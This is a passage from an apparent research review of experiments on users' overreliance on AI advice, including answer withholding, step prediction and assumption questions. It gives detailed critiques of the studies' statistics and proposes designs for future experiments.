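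A smaller study also suggests that wrong advice still influences people who have already given their own answer. In *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, a master's thesis by Yao (2026), participants judged news items before and after seeing AI advice. When the advice was wrong, their final answers matched it about 61 percent of the time, whether or not the interface highlighted the words behind the advice. Some participants had given the same wrong answer before seeing the advice, so this figure does not measure how many the AI misled.

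### Predicting one step at a time

Users can also commit to an answer for each step. In the coat example, the interface would show that the price rises to $240 and ask the customer to work out the discount before revealing step 2. A customer who types $48 and then sees $40 has found the mistake. If the customer committed only to a final answer, they would see that the two totals differ, but not at which step the calculations diverged.

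The closest tests come from programming education. *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared seven ways to make students think about code written by an AI. In Lead-and-Reveal, the software hides the code and asks the student what the program should do next. When the student answers correctly or runs out of attempts, it reveals the next line and asks about the one after that. In Trace-and-Predict, students can see the code from the start but have to predict the values of variables as it runs.

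The first study split 82 students from a data structures course into eight groups, one of which could use the AI's code without any extra step. After four practice tasks, the students wrote two similar programs without AI. The Lead-and-Reveal group scored 58.3 on average, and the group with no extra step scored 31.5. The difference was large but not statistically significant (p = 0.058, against a threshold of 0.007 corrected for seven comparisons), and each group had only 10 or 11 students.

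The second study did not replicate the result. All 42 students used the ordinary interface and improved versions of both techniques. Lead-and-Reveal now asked for short written answers instead of multiple-choice ones.

| | Ordinary interface | Lead-and-Reveal | Trace-and-Predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later score without AI | 57.6 | 55.0 | 64.3 |
| Time on the practice task | 471 seconds | 857 seconds | 1,251 seconds |
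| Task load | 58.9 | 59.6 | 67.1 |

Scores did not differ significantly. Students took 82 percent longer with Lead-and-Reveal than with the ordinary interface, but they did not rate it as more demanding.

Kazemitabaar and colleagues put more weight on another finding, that Lead-and-Reveal helped students judge their own ability. The correlation between students' confidence and their later scores was 0.26, compared with 0.16 for the ordinary interface and 0.15 for Trace-and-Predict. This is weak evidence. The reported p-value of 0.017 fits a sample of 84, which suggests that the analysis counted each student's two test programs as separate observations. A gap of 0.10 between correlations could also easily be due to chance in a study this small.

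These results don't measure overreliance, because the researchers assumed that the AI's code was correct, so the students had no wrong answers to accept or reject. Learning to write better code may help someone spot the AI's mistakes later, but the study didn't test this.

Lead-and-Reveal could even increase overreliance if the AI were wrong, because the software uses the AI's solution as the answer key. If a student had a better idea for the next line, the software would mark it as a mistake and, after a few attempts, show the AI's version as the correct answer. Even when the code was correct, some students who had a different solution in mind found the questions confusing, and one complained of "constantly guessing what the AI was doing". Trace-and-Predict has less of this problem because the values come from running the code, but the student still has to know what the code should do to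 notice that it is wrong.

No trial from 2026 appears to have asked people to predict a reasoning model's answer or next step when some of its steps are wrong. Software for such a trial would need to show the user's predicted step beside the model's without marking either as correct. It would also have to choose which steps to ask about, since a reasoning trace can run to several pages and the second version of Lead-and-Reveal asked roughly nine questions per task.

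## Experiments that show the reasoning but withhold the answer

Answer withholding, unlike a commit-first design, gives people the AI's reasoning before they reach their own conclusion. The reasoning gives them something to work from, so this design could suit problems that people can't solve alone. In the most direct test, by Fernandes and colleagues, people who had to press a button to see the answer solved fewer problems than people who saw it straight away. However, the two groups also used different models and read very different amounts of text, so the button may not have caused the difference.

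### Ten logic problems with the answer behind a button

Fernandes and colleagues analyzed results from 559 people in the United States, who each tried ten problems in the style of the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. One problem quoted Voltaire's remark that common sense is not so common and asked which of five statements was most like it. Each problem appeared beside a chat window, where participants had to send the model at least one message and wait for its reply before moving on. They could ask as many more questions as they liked.

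One group of 187 people saw only the model's answer. Another 189 saw a short summary of its reasoning, followed by the answer. The remaining 183 saw the full reasoning trace and a "Final Answer" button, which they could press or ignore. The researchers had predicted that both groups that saw reasoning would score higher than the group that saw only the answer.

| | Answer only | Summary, then answer | Full trace, answer behind button |
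|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved (out of 10) | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Enjoyment (−3 to 3) | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.32 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 43.9 | 45.6 | 45.2 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 78.5 | 77.7 | 76.0 |
| Mean time for the whole study | 43 minutes | 59 minutes | 51 minutes |

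The summary made no clear difference to scores. The group with the full trace and the button solved 0.72 fewer problems on average than the answer-only group, a gap of about half a standard deviation (p < 0.001). The models alone got five of the ten problems right, so this group did only slightly better than it would have by copying every answer.

People in all three groups thought they had solved about eight problems, but the full-trace group solved fewer than the others, so it overestimated its score the most. Its overestimate was significantly larger than the answer-only group's (p = 0.003), but not clearly larger than the summary group's (p = 0.056). In every group, people's estimates were almost unrelated to their scores, with correlations of 0.10 or less.

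Fernandes and colleagues attribute the overestimates to processing fluency. In their statistical analysis, people who enjoyed the interaction more also overestimated more, and both groups that saw reasoning enjoyed it more than the answer-only group. But this difference in enjoyment accounts for only about a fifth of the gap in overestimation between the full-trace and answer-only groups. The summary group enjoyed the interaction just as much as the full-trace group without losing accuracy, so enjoyment is unlikely to explain the full-trace group's lower scores.

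The paper doesn't separate scores for problems the model got right from those it got wrong, so it has no figure for overreliance, and it is hard to predict the effect with a more accurate model. The loss of 0.72 problems is 7.2 percentage points of accuracy with a model that is right half the time. If the whole loss came from following wrong answers, people corrected about 14 fewer of every 100 model errors, and the same change would lower accuracy by only 0.7 points with a model that is right 95 percent of the time. If it all came from rejecting right answers, the loss with that better model would be almost 14 points.

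The first possibility seems more likely. Scores in the full-trace group varied less than those in the answer-only group (a standard deviation of 1.21 against 1.46) and were closer to the model's own score, as we would expect if more people followed the model. More people in the full-trace group than in the summary group also said they used the chatbot mainly to get answers.

### Effort, trust and time

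Participants' ratings of workload and usability did not differ significantly among the groups, although the researchers had expected the full trace to be the most demanding. The full-trace group trusted the AI more than the answer-only group did, enjoyed using it more, and rated the interface higher on practical qualities such as clarity and efficiency. Average frustration was 30 out of 100 in the full-trace group, 29 in the summary group and 38 in the answer-only group, but the researchers did not report a significance test for frustration alone.

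Users' ratings were a poor guide to performance, as with the six formats that Lim and colleagues compared. The group with the lowest scores gave ratings as good as the summary group's and didn't notice that it was doing worse.

Participants who saw the full trace took 8 minutes longer on average to complete the whole study, including its questionnaires, than those who saw only the answer. That is about 48 seconds per problem, but some of that time was not spent reading the trace or pressing the button. After each problem, both groups that saw reasoning also rated how useful it was, whether it matched the final answer and how confident they were in the model's answer.

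The summary group took 8 minutes longer than the full-trace group, even though it had less to read. Some people in the full-trace group may have skimmed, or the two models may have replied at different speeds.

### What participants did with the trace

Fernandes and colleagues logged all interactions, but their paper doesn't report how many people pressed the button, how soon, or whether they already had an answer in mind. Participants rarely mentioned the button in their comments.

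It would help to know how many participants pressed the button and how soon, because it could have failed in opposite ways. If nearly everyone pressed it at once, the group effectively saw a long trace followed by an answer, with one extra click. If many people never pressed it, they had to work out the model's conclusion from the trace and may have got it wrong. The first seems more likely, because participants had to rate whether the reasoning matched the model's final answer, and they needed to see that answer to do so properly.

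The button may also have hidden little, because Fernandes and colleagues don't describe removing the conclusion from the reasoning trace. Participants could also ask the model for the answer directly, and one described pasting in the question and options and having the model "choose the best answer".

The researchers categorized participants' descriptions of how they had used the chatbot. In the full-trace group, 65 of 183 people used it mainly as a source of answers, and one said they "just followed exactly what it suggested". Another 57 used the reasoning as a guide, such as by asking follow-up questions or having the model break down the problem. Only 38 formed their own answer and then compared it with the model's reasoning, which the button was meant to encourage. Another 19 found the trace a burden.

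People were no more likely to compare the AI's answer with their own view when the answer was behind a button. In the summary group, where the answer was visible, 54 of 189 people (29 percent) described forming their own view first, compared with 21 percent in the full-trace group. By a rough calculation, this gap could be chance, but it gives no sign that withholding the answer made people think for themselves. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that the habit may depend on the user as much as on the interface.

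One person who did compare answers described having "reasoned through the problem myself" while the model was still working, then checking its logic. The wait seems to have prompted this thinking before the button appeared. Others tried to avoid the long text. One called the responses "so incredibly long", and another asked the chatbot to "dumb it down" and shorten its summary. Such requests turned the full trace into something closer to what the summary group saw, which would have made the two groups more alike.

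Participants' accounts of their own thinking are also unreliable. People who rated themselves higher on a questionnaire about planning, monitoring and evaluating their thinking when using AI tended to overestimate their scores more (a correlation of 0.18). A company therefore can't rely on users' statements that they think before pressing the button.

### The model, the text and the button all changed together

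The full-trace group used gpt-oss-20b, and the other two groups used GPT-5. The experiment included three of the six groups needed for a complete set of comparisons.

| | Answer visible | Answer behind a button |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | Tested with GPT-5 | Not tested |
| Summary | Tested with GPT-5 | Not tested |
| Full trace | Not tested | Tested with gpt-oss-20b |

The full-trace group differs from each of the others in its model, text and button, any of which could have lowered the scores. The two models got the same number of problems right, but one could still be harder to use well if it argues more convincingly for its wrong answers or makes mistakes that are harder to spot. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that the models' style, error patterns and fluency could differ.

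They also acknowledge that only the full-trace group had a button, but argue that this makes their result conservative. They think the button should have raised scores by giving people a chance to think before seeing the answer, so the trace itself may be more harmful than they measured.

That argument assumes that withholding the answer helps, or at least does no harm, and an experiment has to test this assumption. Withholding could plausibly do harm. In the Voltaire problem, a trace might make a good case for one statement and reject it two paragraphs later. A reader who stops at the first passage could choose the rejected statement without pressing the button, whereas a reader who has already seen the final answer knows which statement the trace ends up choosing. People may also trust a conclusion more when they have to piece it together, because it feels like their own.

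In Chen, Gao and Liang's hiring experiment, longer reasoning was no more persuasive than brief reasoning. Length could still have an effect here, because even their longer version was a tidy argument, far shorter than many reasoning traces.

The comparison between the summary and the answer alone is much less confounded, because GPT-5 produced both and neither group had a button. Adding a summary raised trust without improving scores. This result is useful for products that display summaries, but it doesn't help a designer decide whether to hide the answer.

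### Explanations without a recommendation

Experiments on nutrition gave more encouraging results for withholding the answer. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) tested whether people learn more when an AI gives them an explanation and leaves the decision to them. The idea came partly from research on navigation. In one study, people found their way equally well with or without arrows on the map telling them where to turn, but those without the arrows learned more about the area.

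Participants saw two meals and chose the one with more carbohydrate, fat, protein or fiber. The 24 questions covered eight facts, such as avocados being a significant source of fat, with three questions per fact. Participants answered the first of the three without help, the second with the kind of help being tested, and the third without help. Improvement from the first question to the second shows the immediate benefit of the help, and improvement from the first to the third shows learning.

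The researchers measured improvement as a share of the possible improvement. A person who goes from 50 to 75 percent correct has made half of it and scores 0.5. If the person does worse, the score is negative.

In the first experiment, 251 people saw the AI's choice and explanation together. In the second, 268 people chose a meal before seeing the AI's choice and explanation. In the third, 221 people saw only the explanation and had to work out which meal it favored. Every participant also answered some questions without AI help and then learned only whether they were right.

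| | Immediate benefit | Same people without AI | Learning | Same people without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice and explanation at once | 0.341 | 0.167 | 0.206 | 0.189 |
| Own answer first, then both | 0.391 | 0.110 | 0.121 | 0.157 |
| Explanation only | 0.422 | 0.158 | 0.342 | 0.138 |

All three designs helped people answer the current question, but only the explanation without a recommended choice led to significantly more learning than no AI. People learned about as much from it as from a correct explanation shown after they had answered, which produced scores of 0.320 to 0.354 across the experiments. A replication with about 300 new participants supported the same conclusions.

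Gajos and Mamykina infer that people read the explanation more carefully when they need it to reach a decision. This is reasonable, since people who skip the explanation are unlikely to remember the fact later. More surprisingly, participants in the commit-first condition often switched to the AI's choice after answering alone, but didn't remember why it was right. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that answering first may reduce overreliance by making people consult their own knowledge, rather than combine it with the AI's. If so, withholding the answer would encourage people to combine the two, which a commit-first design doesn't.

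Gajos and Mamykina's experiments can't show that withholding the answer reduces overreliance, because the simulated AI was always right. Someone who reads the AI's statement that avocados are high in fat and picks the meal with avocado is still relying on the AI. If the statement were false, a careful reader who didn't know that would reason soundly to the wrong answer. They list the effect of AI errors, and whether their design reduces overreliance, as questions for later research.

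Their explanations were also much easier to use than a reasoning trace. Each was a short statement written for a choice between two meals, and the reader needed only one more step to reach the answer. The researchers cite some evidence that withholding the answer works less well when the explanation doesn't focus on the difference between the options. A trace for a law school problem with five options can cover all five and include false starts and changes of direction. The summary in the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues is closer to the nutrition explanations, but no participant saw a summary with the answer hidden.

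The designs also differed slightly in presentation, with green arrows pointing to the explanation when it appeared alone and to the recommended meal in the other designs. Gajos and Mamykina think this had little effect, because people also learned from explanations that appeared after they answered, which had no arrows pointing to them.

A stricter design never reveals an answer. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How can LLMs reduce our own biases* (2025) reports an online experiment in which some participants had to message a chatbot instructed to encourage reflection and not to give answers. Of these participants, 65 percent finished the study attentively, compared with 70 percent of those who had to message an ordinary chatbot and 83 percent of those who could ignore it. Median completion times for the two groups that had to send messages were almost identical, at 9 minutes 48 seconds and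 9 minutes 49 seconds. Most of the drop in attentive completion therefore seems to come from making people use a slow chatbot, with perhaps a little more from withholding answers.

### Hiding part of the solution

Another option is to show the AI's suggestion but only part of the solution behind it, so that the user has to fill in the rest. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues tested these partial explanations in two experiments, with 264 and 210 people, in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025). According to a summary by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, people relied less on wrong answers when they saw a partial solution than when they saw no explanation, and less still when they saw the complete solution.

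The cost-benefit account of overreliance predicts this order if people can easily check the complete solution. A partial solution gives them something to check, but they have to do the missing work themselves, and some will accept the suggestion instead. The result is a problem for the theory that less information makes people think more, and it suggests that designers should not hide steps that readers could use to find a mistake.

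The result is not direct evidence against answer withholding, which hides the conclusion and shows all the steps. In practice, though, a designer has to cut the passages that state the answer, and these may include the step with the mistake. In the coat example, cutting the last line does little harm because the error is in step 2. If the steps correctly gave $192 and the model then wrote $200 as its answer, a reader would need to see both numbers to notice the error. An interface can avoid this problem by restoring the complete trace when the user presses the button.

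People are also more likely to work out the missing answer when they think they can. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, explains that participants engaged with the forcing design when they felt capable of reasoning independently, and otherwise relied on the AI's suggestions. This gives less reason to expect that withholding the answer will help most on problems too hard for the user, since users are most likely to give up on those and take the AI's answer.

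De Jong also reports that need for cognition had a similar effect to the one in the 2021 meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, where forcing mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. The 2021 evidence for that difference was mixed, but the nutrition experiments by Gajos and Mamykina support it. When participants saw explanations alone, those with high need for cognition had a learning score of 0.388, compared with 0.255 for those with low need for cognition (p = 0.02). The two groups did not differ significantly when they received no AI help or saw an explanation after answering. A design that withholds the answer may therefore help some users much more than others, even if its average effect is good.

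### An experiment that would isolate withholding

The simplest test would show everyone the same full trace from the same model, with the answer visible to half the participants and behind a button for the other half. Any difference in results would come from withholding the answer. Fernandes and colleagues propose a larger version that varies both the length of the reasoning and whether people must act to see the answer. Testing all six combinations in the earlier table would do this, and would also show whether a button has any effect when there is no reasoning to read.

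The researchers would need an open-weight model to produce the full traces. They should generate each trace and answer once, write the summary from that trace, and show the stored text to every participant. They would also need to turn off free chat, or participants could ask for the answer and bypass the button.

Before the main experiment, a separate group could read the traces without the final answers and guess what the model concluded. If nearly everyone guesses correctly, the traces already reveal the answers. Researchers could then remove the sentences that reveal them, and make the same cuts for the group that sees the answers from the start. Otherwise, the two groups would differ in what they read as well as in when they saw the answers.

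The software should record whether and when each person presses the button. It should not ask for a tentative answer first, because that would turn the interface into a commit-first design. Every group should answer the same questions after each problem, and people should be able to answer them without having seen the model's answer.

Most importantly, researchers should report separately how often people reach the right answer when the model is right and when it is wrong. An experiment in which the model is right on half the questions would measure both rates efficiently. Researchers could then use these rates to estimate how accurate people would be with a model that is right 80 or 95 percent of the time, although people may behave differently when errors are rare.

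If scores vary as much as they did in the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, about 190 people per group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.4 problems out of ten. The six groups together would need roughly 1,150 people, about twice as many as in the original study. Testing whether withholding works better with a summary than with a full trace would require considerably more people. The researchers should also report how many people drop out of each group. If impatient people leave when they can't see the answer, those who remain may do better simply because they are more willing to think.

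Researchers could also ask a further group "What do you think?" while the model is still working, which is the alternative Fernandes and colleagues prefer. They suggest that contrasting the user's reasoning with the AI's could then improve decisions. However, in an earlier experiment, reported in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), some participants decided first and then saw an explanation of why the AI's choice was better than theirs. They overrelied on the AI about as much as people who saw an ordinary explanation. The researchers suspect that an argument aimed at a person's own choice was persuasive enough to cancel the benefit of deciding first.

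The participants should include people who can solve such problems alone and people who can't. De Jong suggests that withholding may help novices develop their own judgment but feel tedious to experts who can assess the AI's advice directly. The experiment should also last longer than one session, because people who see the same prompt repeatedly may learn to respond without thinking. A "Final Answer" button would be especially easy to press out of habit.

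## Experiments that ask users questions about the reasoning

A question about the AI's reasoning requires a reply and can direct people to a particular step, whereas they can press a "Final Answer" button without thinking. The experiments so far suggest that some questions work better than others, but provide much weaker evidence that asking a question is better than asking none.

### Four kinds of question

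Suppose a café owner asks an AI model whether to open on Sundays, and the model follows this plan:

1. Take the number of customers on a typical Saturday, which is 100.
2. Multiply by the average bill of $10 to estimate Sunday sales at $1,000.
3. Subtract $600 for wages, which leaves $400.
4. Recommend opening, because the café would make money.

The plan wrongly treats Sundays like Saturdays and leaves out ingredients, which cost $5 per customer. Even with 100 customers, the café would lose $100.

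| Kind of question | Example | What the owner might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | What does step 2 take for granted? | Sundays may be quieter than Saturdays |
| What-if | What happens if the estimate in step 2 is wrong? | With fewer than 60 customers, sales would not even cover wages |
| Inference | Does step 4 follow from step 3? | The $400 also has to pay for ingredients |
| Justification | Why do you accept the recommendation? | The only reason is the plan itself |

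The what-if question helps the owner decide what to check by showing how much depends on the estimate, but the reply is the same whether the estimate is right or wrong. The inference question is best suited to finding missing steps, the errors that readers noticed least often in the experiment by Park and colleagues.

The justification question is the easiest to answer without checking anything, since the owner can just type "because it would make $400". The closest test is the chatbot experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, in which typing a response to a warning did not make the warning more effective.

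All four are more specific than asking whether the reasoning contains an error. They also take less work than predicting the next step, because the user can already see the step.

### Questions about an AI's plan for a writing task

Ghosh and colleagues tested the first two kinds in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). They recruited 214 people in the United Kingdom and the United States to review an AI's work on five writing tasks. For each task, GPT-4o had written a plan and a draft based on it, and everyone saw the same text. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft:

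- In a report on reviews of a productivity app, one step said to emphasize the positives, although many reviews were clearly negative.
- In a rewrite of council minutes, the plan left out an essential step.
- In a news summary, the plan included irrelevant steps.

The other two tasks, a library notice and a persuasive essay, had no planted error. The library notice was a short warm-up with a four-step plan, and the other plans had six steps each.

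Every task followed the same order:

1. Participants read the instructions and source material, then clicked "AI Assist Me" to see the plan, followed by the draft.
2. They rated how well they understood the plan and how ready the plan and draft were to use, from 1 to 5.
3. They answered their group's questions or, in the control group, clicked "Proceed".
4. They rated readiness again and wrote feedback on what needed to change, or "No feedback" if nothing did.
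5. They rated the workload.

The 45 people in the **Assumptions** group had to choose at least one step and answer a question about its assumptions. They could select from options written by GPT-4o or type their own reply. On average, they did this for several steps.

The 50 people in the **What-if** group picked the step they considered most critical and described what would happen if it failed or changed. They could answer "No impact". Another 59 people answered the assumption questions and then the what-if questions. The control group had 60 people.

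The researchers used the written feedback to measure overreliance (accepting a plan with a planted error), underreliance (rejecting a sound plan), and accuracy (identifying the planted error or correctly finding nothing wrong).

The control group rated the plan twice and wrote feedback, which is much more than an ordinary user would do, and its members knew that good feedback could earn a bonus. The experiment therefore tested whether questions help people who already have good reason to look for problems.

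### Assumption questions did better than what-if questions

| Measure | Order of the groups | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | Lowest with Assumptions, highest with What-if | Assumptions lower than What-if (p = 0.008) |
| Underreliance | Lowest with Assumptions, highest in the control group | None |
| Accurate feedback | Assumptions, combined, control, What-if | Assumptions higher than What-if (p = 0.04) |
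| Changed their readiness rating | Assumptions, combined, What-if, control | Assumptions higher than What-if and control (p = 0.03 for each) |
| Workload of the whole task | | None (p = 0.39) |
| Helpfulness of the questions | Highest for combined | Combined higher than Assumptions (p = 0.0001) and What-if (p = 0.01) |

People who answered Assumptions questions overrelied less than people who answered what-if questions, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. Ghosh and colleagues' conclusion that the Assumptions questions "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore broader than the result supports. The experiment can't rule out that what-if questions made people worse at noticing errors. Ghosh and colleagues also conclude that the Assumptions questions didn't add to the workload.

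The paper shows the overreliance rates only in a chart, but the test statistics imply a gap of roughly 15 to 19 percentage points between the two groups, unless overreliance was very rare or very common. A gap that large would be useful. The Assumptions group also had the lowest underreliance, so there is no sign that the questions simply made people reject more plans.

However, the p-value of 0.008 is probably too low. The reported effect size fits a sample of 285 (95 people times three flawed tasks), so the test seems to have counted each person's three reviews as independent. Someone who misses one error is more likely to miss the next, so three reviews from one person provide less information than three from different people.

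Uneven dropout could also have affected the results. The researchers assigned people to the four groups in rotation, so the groups should have started at almost the same size, but the Assumptions group ended with 15 fewer people than the control group. If its less patient members left, those who remained may already have been more careful. The questions probably didn't cause the extra dropout, because the combined group had to answer the same questions plus others and still ended with 59 people.

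The two kinds of question differed in format as well as subject. Assumption questions offered ready-made replies about the particular step, while what-if questions used the same template for every task and required participants to write their own replies. The ready-made replies may have given participants ideas they would not have had alone. A fairer comparison would offer model-written options for both kinds of question.

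The readiness ratings are also less informative than they look, because the researchers counted any change of judgment as reconsidering, even a change from a correct judgment to a wrong one.

Participants gave the highest ratings to the combination of what-if and assumption questions, and the difference between What-if and Assumptions was not significant. The paper's abstract says participants found the what-if questions most helpful, but the ratings don't support this. In separate interviews with 12 people who tried both kinds, six preferred assumption questions overall and four preferred what-if questions.

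### A statistical model that reverses the ranking

The researchers also fitted a mixed-effects model, which allows for repeated reviews by the same person and for differences in thinking style and experience with AI. This should have been the more reliable analysis, but its published results rank the groups in reverse order.

| | Adjusted rate of accurate feedback | Rate if the model's coding is reversed |
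|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 33% | 67% |
| Combined | 42% | 58% |
| Control | 52% | 48% |
| What-if | 58% | 42% |

In the published model, the odds of accurate feedback in the Assumptions group were 0.45 times those in the control group (95 percent interval 0.27 to 0.75, p = 0.002). Taken literally, this means the recommended questions made people considerably worse at reviewing the AI's work. But the Assumptions group was the most accurate in the raw ranking, and the researchers describe the model's result as consistent with that ranking.

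The likeliest explanation is that the model used 1 for inaccurate feedback and 0 for accurate feedback, the reverse of what the appendix states. Three details fit this explanation:

- The reversal applies to all four groups.
- The tasks with planted errors also switch places with the others. People gave less accurate feedback on them in the raw data but more accurate feedback according to the model.
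- The appendix interprets the model as showing that assumption questions reduced incorrect judgments, which makes sense only if the percentages are error rates.

If so, the right-hand column above gives the true rates, and assumption questions roughly doubled the odds of accurate feedback compared with the control. That would support the paper's conclusion more strongly than the raw results do.

But a coding mistake would not also explain why the Assumptions and What-if groups are 25 points apart in the model when the raw test statistics imply a gap of about 12 points at most. Adjustment can widen a gap, but it would be surprising for it to double one.

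The follow-up comparisons also look wrong. The 19-point difference between Assumptions and the control has a p-value of 0.33, while the 9-point difference between Assumptions and the combined group has a p-value of 0.06. The control and combined groups were almost the same size, so the larger difference should have the smaller p-value.

Only the underlying data can show which reading is right. Until the researchers correct or explain the model, designers have some reason to choose assumption questions over what-if questions, but no firm reason to expect either to work better than a request for feedback. The model also combines overreliance and underreliance in one measure, so even a corrected version would not show how much of any benefit came from catching errors.

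### How the questions changed what people looked at

The interviews suggest why assumption questions could help. Five of the 12 participants first concentrated on the draft and paid less attention to the plan. The questions prompted participants to return to the plan, and often to the source material. One participant had skimmed the draft for the app report without knowing how to check it. After seeing a question about assumptions, this participant noticed that one step seemed to rely on information missing from the reviews.

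What-if questions worked less directly. Participants rarely traced how a failed step would affect the rest of the plan, and mostly used the question to check whether the plan made sense. This may be because imagining that a step fails doesn't show whether the step was a good idea. If the step about emphasizing positives fails, for example, the result is just a less positive report. Asking what the step assumes leads more naturally to the thought that the reviews may not be positive.

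Neither question was well suited to the council minutes, where the error was a missing step. Participants could ask themselves about any step in the plan by using the button beside it, but the missing step had no button. An inference question such as "What else would you need to do before this draft is ready?" might have worked better. The study was not designed to compare types of error, and it had only one task for each type.

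### Turning an explanation into a question

In *Don’t Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested inference questions with 204 people, who judged whether socially divisive statements were logically valid. One statement, quoted in Business Digest's *Don’t believe everything AI tells you*, was that violent video games cause aggression, and the evidence given was that one player stabbed another after losing a game of Counter-Strike. The AI asked, in effect, whether one aggressive player means that everyone who plays such games is aggressive.

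People recognized logically flawed statements significantly better with these questions than with no feedback. They also did better than people who saw ordinary explanations from an AI that was always correct. A question may prompt more careful thought than an explanation because it leaves the reader to draw the conclusion. Participants also wanted more information before deciding, according to the MIT Media Lab's project page.

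These results are encouraging for the question format, but they don't show that questions reduce overreliance. Participants judged other people's arguments with help from a reliable system, and each question pointed to the right place. When users review a reasoning trace, the AI's own argument may be flawed, and the location of the flaw isn't known in advance.

The questions may also have given away the answer. Most people would suspect that the answer to "Does this mean that everyone who plays is aggressive?" is no. If such questions only make people more suspicious, they will reject both valid and flawed statements more often.

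Designers can reduce this problem by asking about sound steps as well as doubtful ones, in the same words. In the coat example, "Which price does this percentage apply to?" can be asked about both steps. The question doesn't hint at whether a step is correct, but answering it reveals the mistake in step 2 and confirms that step 1 is correct.

### When users can edit the answer

Accepting and rejecting are clear choices when an AI recommends a diagnosis or a price, but people who write with AI can keep half a sentence and rewrite the rest. The experiment in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* shows how this complicates cognitive forcing. Its 34 participants, all employees of one large company, wrote replies to questions about topics such as leave, health insurance and travel. They could consult a company document and a reply suggested by a language model.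 In four of the eight tasks, the suggested reply was a hallucination that sounded relevant but had no support in the document.

Each participant used one of three features in half of the tasks. **Formulate** had participants write their own reply before seeing the AI's, which makes it a commit-first design. **Read First** showed the document before the rest of the task. **Highlight** colored the sentences in the document that most resembled the AI's suggestion. None of the features had participants answer questions about reasoning, but the results are relevant to any design that has users type something before they edit an AI's text.

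Participants used 92 percent of the sound suggestions and only 13 percent of the hallucinated ones, a discrimination score of about 78 points. The features did not significantly change how people responded to hallucinations or significantly reduce the harm that hallucinations did to the quality of the replies. With so little overreliance and only 34 people, the experiment had little chance of detecting a benefit. Participants were told to check the suggestion against a document of about 550 words on the screen. The suggestions came from Flan-T5, a much weaker model than those in use in late 2026, which may have made its mistakes easier to spot.

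How people used wrong suggestions is more revealing than how often they used them. A customer asked about paying for a personal hotel stay, and the AI wrongly suggested that the corporate credit card was fine. One participant kept that sentence and added the correct rule, to use a personal card, so the finished reply included both instructions. The participant had found the right information but did not use it to reject the wrong suggestion.

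Writing a reply first did not prevent this kind of influence. One participant in the Formulate group initially wrote that they did not have the information. After seeing the AI's hallucinated reply about retirement benefits, they replaced their answer with a confident paraphrase of the AI's mistake.

A question about the reasoning could have the same weakness. A user might correctly reply that step 2 of the café plan assumes busy Sundays, then leave the recommendation to open unchanged. Software can reduce this risk by showing the reply beside the sentence it affects and asking the user whether that sentence still holds. Researchers should also check the finished text for contradictions, since counting how many people used the AI's suggestion would not reveal them.

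In the same experiment, forcing on some tasks may have made people less careful on others. When the features were off, people in the Formulate group used the AI's text in 61 percent of tasks, compared with 42 percent in the Highlight group. The researchers suggest that people who had to write first on other tasks were saving effort on these. The difference was not significant (p = 0.09), and using more AI text is not necessarily a mistake. Still, this possible effect is worth testing for before adding questions to a product that would ask them only occasionally.

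### A display that asks no question

Some designers try to encourage reflection by showing users how much they have borrowed from the AI. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, first measured this borrowing among 47 people who wrote about a short story by O. Henry. Each person completed one task with an AI suggestion and one without. Two texts about the same story will resemble each other anyway, so the researchers also compared the suggestions with writing by people who had not seen them.

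Seeing a complete answer from the AI raised the overlap in vocabulary from 0.104 to 0.128 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the match in positive or negative tone rose from 0.070 to 0.147. Seeing only key points and a structure did not significantly raise the overlap in vocabulary. Of the 37 people who said they had used the suggestion, 22 said it gave them direction and 10 mentioned its wording.

Welzel and Vincent then built an editor with bars that rise as a draft becomes more similar to the AI's text. Four students tried it while thinking aloud. One noticed that a bar "jumped up" after they pasted in text, and another tried to push the bars down. A third concluded from the low bars that they could rely on the AI more.

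The bars showed how much text users had borrowed, but not whether it was right. The suggestions in the main experiment contained no errors, so copying them was not overreliance. A user can also lower the bars by rewording a false claim, which keeps the mistake and makes it look like the user's own. With four participants and no comparison group, the trial shows only that some people notice such a display. A question about a particular claim would give users something to check.

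### Answering by rote

The what-if questions in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment would be especially easy to answer without thinking, because their wording never changed and "No impact" was always an acceptable answer. The assumption questions varied from step to step, but a participant could tick the first option and move on, because the software never marked an answer wrong.

The experiment showed little sign of this. People answered more assumption questions than they had to, and the steps they chose as critical varied sensibly with the task. But they were in a paid session of about an hour, with a bonus for good feedback. De Jong points out that researchers have mostly tested forcing and similar prompts in single sessions. Someone who reviews 30 AI plans a week for a year has far more opportunity to learn the quickest acceptable reply.

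Questions with one correct answer are harder to answer by rote. The café owner has to check the plan to answer "How much does the plan allow for ingredients?", and the answer, nothing, shows that the plan omits ingredient costs. But software needs the correct answer to mark the user's. If it takes that answer from the AI's reasoning, it will mark users wrong for disagreeing with a mistaken step, as the programming exercise Lead-and-Reveal would.

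A safer method is to grade only answers that the software can check against the source, such as a date in a contract or a patient's weight. For judgments, the software can record the user's reply without grading it and show it beside the AI's reasoning. Some people will still type nonsense, but asking less often, and only where the AI is likely to be wrong, would make this less likely to become a habit.

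### Questions written by a model

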